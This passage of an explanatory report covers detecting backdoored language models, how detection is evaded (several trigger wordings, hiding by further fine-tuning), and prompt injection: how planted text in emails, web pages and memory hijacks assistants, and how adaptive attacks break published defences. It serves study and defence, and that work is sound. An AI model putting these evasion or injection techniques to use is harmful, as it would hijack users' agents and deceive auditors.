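Testing more tasks doesn't necessarily help either. When the researchers skipped the shortlist and examined all 141 tasks, the audit took about 31 times as much computing. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. With so many tasks to check, some harmless phrase usually passed the threshold.

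Access to the weights did not help in this case. The method put the right task on its shortlist for 73 of the 108 models, while comparing internal activity did so for at most 29. Comparing internal activity was perfectly reliable only when the auditor also had a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, and an auditor with such a model would hardly need the suspect one.

The method depends on the attacker's task being on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. Extensive ordinary fine-tuning can also hide the change. In a smaller test on 12 poisoned models, the method named the right task for 8 when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. An attacker can also spread the content over several wordings. Most such attempts weakened the attack, but one that rotated among five names still worked and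 escaped detection.

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none of them. It extracted pieces of the planted content, but the models had no trigger for it to reconstruct. It flagged two of four other models that had explicit triggers. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect therefore has to pay for several different audits.

### The cost of one audit, and of the next

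A single audit of a small model can take little computing time. In Sun and colleagues' main set-up, producing a fine-tuned model's 90 replies for one task took 2.3 minutes on an H100, a graphics processor used in data centres. The three tasks on the shortlist therefore take about 7 minutes. The original model has to answer as well, but an auditor can reuse its replies for every model derived from it. Doubling the length of the replies doubled the time. When the auditor already knew the task, it also raised the number of poisoned models detected from 64 to 69.

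Auditing all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face once, at 7 minutes each, would take about 380,000 processor-hours, or 43 years on a single H100. This is a rough estimate, since many of the repositories don't contain language models and some contain much larger ones.

Audits also have to be repeated, because a clean result applies to one set of weights and any later training can change the model's behaviour. Even clean fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A company that keeps 20 fine-tuned versions of a model and updates each one monthly would need 240 audits a year. If all the models were clean and the false alarm rate were 1 in 30, it would have about eight false alarms a year to investigate. A person could dismiss a phrase like "make sure" in seconds, but assessing a subtle change in the security of generated code could take much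 longer.

Staff time may cost more than computing in an audit. In Anthropic's test, a researcher who normally works on its audits spent up to two hours on five models. Without that work, the automated tool would have missed two saboteur models. The researchers had also built the tool and written about 700 scenarios for it beforehand.

The largest cost may come after an audit finds a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The methods tested in TrojAI could weaken a backdoor, but they reduced the model's accuracy and couldn't guarantee that the backdoor was gone. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the developer can return to the earlier version and fine-tune it again on different data. If it came from pretraining, the only sure remedy is to find and remove the poisoned documents, then repeat the whole training run. If the model is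 open-weight, copies with the backdoor will stay in circulation whatever the developer does.

### Who pays

The developer is in the best position to audit a model because it has the weights, the earlier versions and the training data. One audit by the developer also benefits every user. But users would have to trust the result, and the developer or one of its staff may be the attacker.

A site that hosts models could check each one once for everyone who downloads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) mentions that the company already scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malware. A scan for backdoors takes more computation, because the host has to run the model instead of just examining its files.

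The company that deploys a model often has the least access to it, but it can't leave all the auditing to others. It may have fine-tuned the model after others checked it, and it knows best which tasks matter. The recruitment firm in the earlier example could test its assistant on thousands of CVs from its own files, which outside auditors are unlikely to have. If it keeps the original model, it can also make the kind of comparison Sun and colleagues recommend.

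### What the law requires

The EU AI Act addresses this kind of attack most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to have measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. These measures must cover prevention, detection and response, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular test or minimum detection rate. Article 55 requires general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to undergo evaluations, including adversarial testing, and to have adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention data poisoning.

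Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The companies best able to afford the audits will pay for them, but the requirement doesn't cover a small firm that uploads an altered copy of someone else's model. Auditing a company annually also differs from searching each new set of weights, and a model may be updated many times between audits.

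The US federal approach is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is long enough for any of the audits above, but access alone doesn't require anyone to look for a backdoor. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests include a search for backdoors.

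## Why do deployed models follow instructions hidden in the text they read?

A model that passes every audit for backdoors can still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Prompt injection needs no hidden trigger because it exploits the model's ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which developers deliberately trained into it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write such a page can plant instructions in other people's sessions. The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. The planted instructions steered the models, in most cases for the rest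 of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when Bing Chat read it on a page.

### One sequence of tokens

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no attacker. An email assistant is instructed to summarise emails, to send messages only when the user asks, and to ignore any requests inside the emails. The user asks for a summary. One email, from a colleague called Daniel, describes a team-building event and asks the recipient to send back a confirmation. Daniel meant the request for a person, but the model, Phi-3-medium, issues the command to send the confirmation.

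The assistant handles the request in four steps:

1. The application joins the standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one text, with markers to show where each part begins.
2. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "send" gets the same embedding in Daniel's email as in the user's request.
3. In each layer, the model updates the numbers at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions. This process is called attention, and its weights determine how much each earlier token contributes.
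4. The numbers at the last position determine the next token, which may belong to a summary or to a command that sends a message.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the update in step 3 as a sum of two parts:

update = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted tokens) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted tokens)

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on token *j* and vⱼ is the information the token contributes. If the second part were always zero, Daniel's request couldn't have any effect, but the model couldn't summarise the email either.

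Training makes the problem worse. Zverev and colleagues attribute models' failure to separate instructions from data partly to how developers build chatbots, which have to follow instructions anywhere in the input. A user may put the request before a pasted document, after it or in the middle. A model trained on such examples learns to recognise an instruction largely by its wording.

To measure how well models keep the two apart, Zverev and colleagues wrote 9,160 test cases. Each contains a task, some data and a harmless extra question, such as what to call a group of crows. The researchers put the question first among the instructions and then in the data. If the task is to judge the mood of a text and the word "murder" turns up in the reply, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The score is

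separation = (cases answered only when the question is an instruction) ÷ (all cases answered when it is an instruction)

A model that perfectly separated instructions from the text it reads would score 1, but none of the tested models scored high. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models worse at carrying out real instructions.

### How a model judges who is speaking

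The markers in step 1 are supposed to show the model which text came from the user and which came from a tool, such as a browser or a mailbox. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether they do by wrapping identical web text in different markers and training a linear probe to recover the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the text was always the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

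They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the markers for tool output. In four open-weight models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that these messages came from the user, and at most 20% that they came from a tool. If the markers governed how the models represent text, the probe should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, the models represented text that sounded like a user as user text, whatever its label. A plain statement that the text came from the user could have a similar effect.

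Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time but changing the text around it. The attack worked in 2% of attempts where the command scored as least like a user's message on the probe, and in 70% where it scored as most like one. The surrounding text might also have made the command more persuasive in some other way, but the probe's score still predicted success among attempts that all presented the command as the user's, which supports the researchers' explanation.

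The probe learned to recognise the markers, so they must leave some trace in the model's activity. The model therefore has information about where text came from, but the style of the text can outweigh it.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and change what the query does. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the query with a blank where the name should go. The database parses the query and determines what operation to perform before it fills in the blank. It then treats the contents as a value to look up, even if they are valid SQL.

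David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C describes training models to favour real instructions, or marking which text is data, as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

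David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage it can do. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, made a similar argument at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

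Even with a grammar for prompts, whether a model should obey a sentence would still depend on what the user wants as well as on who wrote it. The blank in a database query serves one simple purpose, whereas an email is supposed to influence the answer. If Daniel writes that the event has moved to Friday, the summary should mention it. If the user asks what Daniel wants, the model has to understand his request without carrying it out. And if the user says to follow the installation steps on a web page, the model should act on a stranger's instructions.

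David C predicts that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Two recent papers try to prove a stronger claim.

### The argument from overlapping representations

Pant and colleagues ask how well an ideal judge could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at a model's internal representations. If the judge sees equal amounts of each, the lowest possible error rate is

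P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations produced by trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. The judge's best strategy is to guess the source that produces a given representation more often. This guess can be wrong only where the distributions overlap. The overlap is 1 − TV, and the judge's error rate is half of that, so the error is 25% at a TV of 0.5 and 1% at 0.98.

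For single embeddings, the overlap is certain, because a word has the same embedding whoever writes it. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the tokenizer. But a model's response depends on its internal states after several layers, which also reflect the surrounding text and the markers. The paper assumes that the distributions of these states overlap. If they do, the error can't be zero, but it could be tiny. If TV were 0.999999, the judge would be wrong once in two million cases.

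The paper's measurements don't show how large the error is. Pant and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. These figures are maximum mean discrepancies and can't be converted into total variation (TV) distances. The two groups also contained different texts, so the figures reflect differences in subject and style as well as in source.

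Even a reliable figure for TV would not measure how often attacks succeed. A 1% error is an average over ordinary text, but an attacker can look for wording that falls in the overlap. Pant and colleagues account for this by letting the attacker choose the untrusted text. They expect, but do not prove, that the judge's error approaches 50% as the attacker puts in more effort. On the other hand, a model that mistakes the source of a request may still refuse it for other reasons.

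The paper also argues that training can't guarantee protection, because a developer can train a model on only a finite number of attacks, while the same request can be written in endlessly many ways, including in other languages, with odd spellings or with meaningless additions. This is true of almost anything a model learns from examples, and it doesn't mean that the model will fail. In the paper's test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injections, although the attacks changed the length and wording of their replies.

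The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any vendor who claims that a model of the usual design is perfectly protected. It gives no reason to think that all such models are equally easy to attack. It also doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems where software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

### The argument about wrappers

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. They give a computer-checked proof that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

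- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The proof also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that no gap separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. The simplest case is a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is also its danger score and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, its output can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper has let through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

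This argument doesn't apply to a wrapper that blocks prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and sends everything else to 0. Every result is safe and no safe prompt changes, but the wrapper jumps at 0.5, so it isn't continuous. Many real filters also jump, since they either accept a prompt or reject it, and the researchers list blocklists and classifiers among the defences their theorem doesn't cover.

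They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to 82 kinds of prompt, arranged on a grid by how indirect the request was and how much it appealed to authority. Sixty-six were unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could jump up to eight squares across the grid left none unsafe.

The continuous case may also be less worrying than it sounds. The theorem guarantees only that some prompt exactly at the threshold gets through, and a developer can set the threshold low enough that such a prompt is harmless. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region stays unsafe only if the danger rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how far the wrapper can reduce it.

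Continuity is an awkward assumption for text, which consists of separate tokens, so the researchers prove a version for finite sets of prompts. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A blocker does this whenever it replaces an attack with a standard harmless message. The loss of information matters little to security, as long as the operator keeps the original prompt for investigation.

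Blocking has a practical weakness that the theorem doesn't cover: a real filter has to estimate how dangerous each prompt is. The wrapper in the example on the line works because it has every prompt's exact danger score. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts whose danger a real filter underestimates.

### Attempts at separation inside the model

Since neither proof rules out better models, researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model. The simplest method is to put delimiters around untrusted text. If these are ordinary characters, an attacker can type a fake one to make the data appear to end early. An application can prevent this by using reserved delimiters, which are special tokens that only it may insert. But in Ye and colleagues' experiment, style had more influence than the markers even though the markers were genuine. Natanzi and Tang also conclude that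 delimiters are useful but don't create a hard security boundary.

Developers can also fine-tune the model to obey only the text in the instruction block, using methods such as StruQ and SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) broke both methods with white-box attacks.

**Instruction hierarchies.** Large developers train models to rank the sources of instructions. In OpenAI's version, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, the order is system, developer, user, tool. The model starts with all possible responses and goes down the list. At each role *i*, it applies this rule:

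Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that the higher roles allow, and Cᵢ is the set that role *i* asks for. So the model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones.

Taken literally, this rule wouldn't stop the assistant from answering Daniel, because it could follow both the user's instructions and the email's by summarising the email and sending the confirmation. The hierarchy helps only if a higher role has forbidden acting on emails, as the standing instructions in the example did. The model then has to apply that rule reliably, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evidence that just stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little.

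Guo and colleagues train models to follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones. Each task gives the model a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the first one break the rule, tries it out and revises it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for keeping to the rule. Some tasks reward it for answering harmless requests that look forbidden, so that it can't score well by refusing everything. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On ordinary requests, its replies were preferred to those of an older model, o1, slightly less often than before (66% of the time, down from 71%).

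This kind of training depends on the developer thinking of the right conflicts. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases where two sources gave the model different goals. Daniel's email seems to be such a case, since the user wants a summary and the email asks for a reply. Training on conflicts between goals made two smaller open-weight models follow the hierarchy better on a wide range of new tasks.

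**Separate embeddings.** *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes step 2 of the process so that a word has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The method takes the numbers in each data token's embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a). Nothing Daniel writes can undo the rotation, because the application decides which text counts as data.

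The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models trained with delimiters. When the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was providing protection.

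Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. But its results suggest that a model can distinguish instructions from data and still follow instructions injected into the data. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could distinguish the two perfectly from the start of processing. Yet on one set of attacks, injections still succeeded 28% of the time with ASIDE, on average across the six models, compared with 46% with delimiters.

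ASIDE was also designed for single exchanges in which the application can label the data in advance. Agents work in many steps, and in a later test an ASIDE model rarely used tools correctly. It completed only 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark.

**Attention gates.** That test comes from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which changes step 3 instead. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which gather information for different purposes. Some help the model follow instructions, while others copy or compare text. Shilov and colleagues give each head gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and markers. Suppose a head pays equal attention to the user's request and to Daniel's. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the user's request would get 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, of the attention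 the two share. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read and summarise the email.

This adds only 46,080 numbers to train in a model with 70 billion parameters. The model kept nearly all its ability on standard tests, perhaps because the method changes so little. This included tests where fine-tuning with SecAlign greatly reduced performance. The model also withstood adaptive attacks better, although attackers with enough computing power still succeeded.

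### Injections that last beyond one conversation

All these designs rely on the application to label text correctly, which becomes harder when the application stores text for later. Many assistants search a retrieval store, a collection of documents split into passages. When a user asks a question, the application fetches the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's context. A passage that an attacker planted can sit unused for months until somebody asks about its subject. If a whole company shares the store, the passage can reach every employee who asks a similar question, and each question gives the attack another chance to work.

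An injection can persist across sessions when a model has long-term memory. Greshake and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple store for notes, and an injection in one session made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when it began following the attacker's instructions again. In another demonstration, an email assistant forwarded an injection to the people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read it.

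Stored text can mislead an assistant even when it isn't an instruction. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an experiment by the security company Forcepoint with a travel assistant that remembers trusted booking advice and its user's preferences. A web page contained text that people couldn't see but the application extracted for the model. The assistant saved this text as a useful fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel provider.

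Separating instructions from data gives little protection against this attack. By the time the user asks for advice, the memory contains only a false statement about a travel company, and the assistant is meant to use the statements it has stored. The statement may also have been relabelled as trusted. Shilov and colleagues' method usually treats the model's own output as trusted, so if an assistant summarises a malicious page in a note and the application later treats the note as the model's own words, the page's claims become trusted too.

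An application could prevent this by recording the source of every note and treating notes from untrusted pages as untrusted, however often the model rewrites them. Forcepoint recommends checking each memory before the assistant saves it, then rejecting or quarantining risky ones, marking them as untrusted, or asking the user to confirm them. A record of sources would also let the operator delete every note that came from a malicious page. Without it, an email's contents may stay in the assistant's memory after someone deletes the email.

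## How well do prompt-injection defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Pandya and colleagues needed a model's weights to break StruQ and SecAlign, and an attacker who sends a malicious email seldom has them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences against persistent attacks, mostly without using the weights. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

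### Twelve defences of four kinds

Prompting defences change only the text the model receives, for example by marking the trusted parts or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks, or add a filter, usually a smaller model, that blocks suspicious input. A fourth kind relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material it read probably caused that action.

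The researchers attacked these defences with a program that proposed many wordings of an injection, scored how close each one came to its goal, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the candidates, and in another, the researchers also trained that model with reinforcement learning to write better ones. They picked the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

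| Kind | Defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
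| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates can't be compared between rows, because the team tested most defences on the benchmark that each one's developers had used. The contrast with earlier results is clearest for the first two prompting defences and MetaSecAlign. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

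The human contestants did at least as well as the software. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it.

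Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, with no tight limit on computing power. By their standard, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors is broken, though it might still deter a casual spammer. The attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which many real products don't reveal. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces a rival attack tool, notes that the team didn't fully disclose its reinforcement-learning method, so other researchers can't easily repeat that part of the work. Even with these limitations, the results undermine the developers' claims of near-zero attack success, which they had offered as evidence of security.

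### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

In most of machine learning, test examples resemble the data the model will later be used on, so a model that recognises 98% of test photographs will recognise about 98% of similar ones. An attacker, however, writes the next injection after the defence is in place and keeps only the wordings that work. MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo was accurate for the attacks tested, but it did not predict the 96% success rate of attacks adapted to the defence.

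Developers train defences on publicly known attacks, or adjust their prompts until those attacks fail, and then test the defences on the same attacks. A defence built this way may block those attacks without fixing the weakness they exploit. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Many of the successful injections disguised the attacker's task as a routine step that the user's task required. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block a lot of ordinary office email, and the filters in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

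Fixed lists of test attacks also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests in September 2026 because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Even a new, adaptive test can show only that one team with one budget failed to break the model.

### When a bigger set of training attacks doesn't help

Instead of training a model on a fixed list of attacks, a developer can have software generate new ones continually and train the model on those that work. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this approach depends on the software that finds the attacks. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and collected every injection that worked. They then trained two small open-weight models on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by having the model imitate correct behaviour.

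Each trained agent then faced three new kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo tasks. One used a fixed set of injections, and the other two rewrote their injections up to about 250 times per task. The last two columns of the table show the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

| Model | Attack tool | Practice tasks hijacked | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
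|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith found more working attacks on both models, but its collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think this is partly because many of its attacks were the same trick in different words. Once a tool finds a claim that works on an agent, such as that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating that claim across tasks. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can be enough to make an attack count as different.

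To check this, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic tricks. Another model graded from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on the other. PISmith's score stopped rising early in the run and sometimes fell. Thousands of later successes added almost no new tricks.

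The evidence that a bigger collection of attacks does harm is weak. Only one of the four comparisons differs by more than two tasks, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them. The study better supports a weaker conclusion, that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to how much protection the set provides. If a vendor claims to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, a buyer would learn more by asking how many different tricks they contained.

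He and colleagues then built a tool that earns an extra reward for a working attack based on a new trick. Agents trained on the attacks it collected lost at most 4 of the 40 tasks to the attackers with about 250 tries. The training also taught agents to check whether each action served the user's request, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. The agents also stayed useful, with the protected Qwen3-4B completing 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training. Standard training had cut Llama's completion rate from 40% to between 15% and 30%, perhaps because an agent can learn to avoid attacks by giving up whenever a document contains anything that sounds like an order.

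### What the leading developers report

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. These rates are per query, so if attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of at least one success, down from about 98%. The test uses the same GPT-Red approach as the training, so it may overstate the model's resistance.

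Gray Swan, a security company, provides a better check. It collects injections from public attack competitions, uses them to test models from several developers, and reports the chance that at least one succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table gives those figures, along with results from Anthropic's own tests of computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen.

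| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, earlier test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
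| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the comparison on 1,130 attacks from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

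GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Anthropic and OpenAI published results on different sets of attacks. It scored 20% on one set and 27% on the other, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra, because the gap between their scores is proportionally much larger than the gap between Sol's two scores, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

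The 63% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 already covers 100 attempts, so compounding it again would be a mistake. The attempts were far from independent. If they had been, a 4.7% chance of success on each would have given 99% after 100. The actual rate was much lower, most likely because the model was easy to hijack in some scenarios and very hard to hijack in others. An attacker may therefore need only a few tries in one scenario and never succeed in another.

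The published comparison for Google's models predates Gemini 4. The Decoder places Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a group with attack success rates as high as 92%.

The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 failed most of the computer-use tests when the attacker had 200 tries, but it withstood all 200 in a restricted coding environment. For the newer Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent, Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. How safe this makes the agent depends on what the 0.41% is a share of. If it is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent is far safer if it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded.

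Browser agents have improved most. According to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 80% of browser tests without safeguards and 7% with them. A few months later, they beat Claude Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 tests without safeguards and none with them. They then beat Opus 5 in 3.7% of tests without safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios with an "auto mode" that checks what the model reads and reviews risky actions before they happen. The Space Lab doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario. An earlier browser test by Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of attacks that succeeded, which is lower than the chance of at least one success.

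Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Newer models seem to have kept these gains. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Cheaper models matter too, because companies use them for large volumes of routine work. Pogorelec (2026) reports a clear improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

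### Nearly solved, or never solved?

These figures support the optimistic view. In November 2025, an attacker with ten tries succeeded against one of the most resistant models a third of the time. By July 2026, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against its successor 2% of the time, although the two tests used different sets of attacks. A headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved injection for browser agents.

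Developers have been more cautious. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same Decoder article. ITPro reports that the company called it a long-term security problem after its own testers attacked Atlas, its AI browser. Bruce Schneier, an independent security specialist, had put it more strongly in August 2025, writing that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote before the largest improvements, but his objection concerns how the models work, and developers haven't removed the confusion between instructions and data that causes the problem.

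The two views are compatible. Success rates measure how often known attacks work today. A falling rate doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail, which is what the developers' warnings are about.

Gray Swan's results are also weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than they appear. Skilled people wrote the attacks, but the benchmark is a fixed collection. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's test come from competitions in early 2026, and Astra came out in September, so nobody adjusted the attacks to Astra's weaknesses. Fifteen attempts is also a small number by the standards of Nasr and colleagues. The result for Opus 5 averages only 28 scenarios, so a single scenario in which it reliably failed would have raised its failure rate by about 3.6 points.

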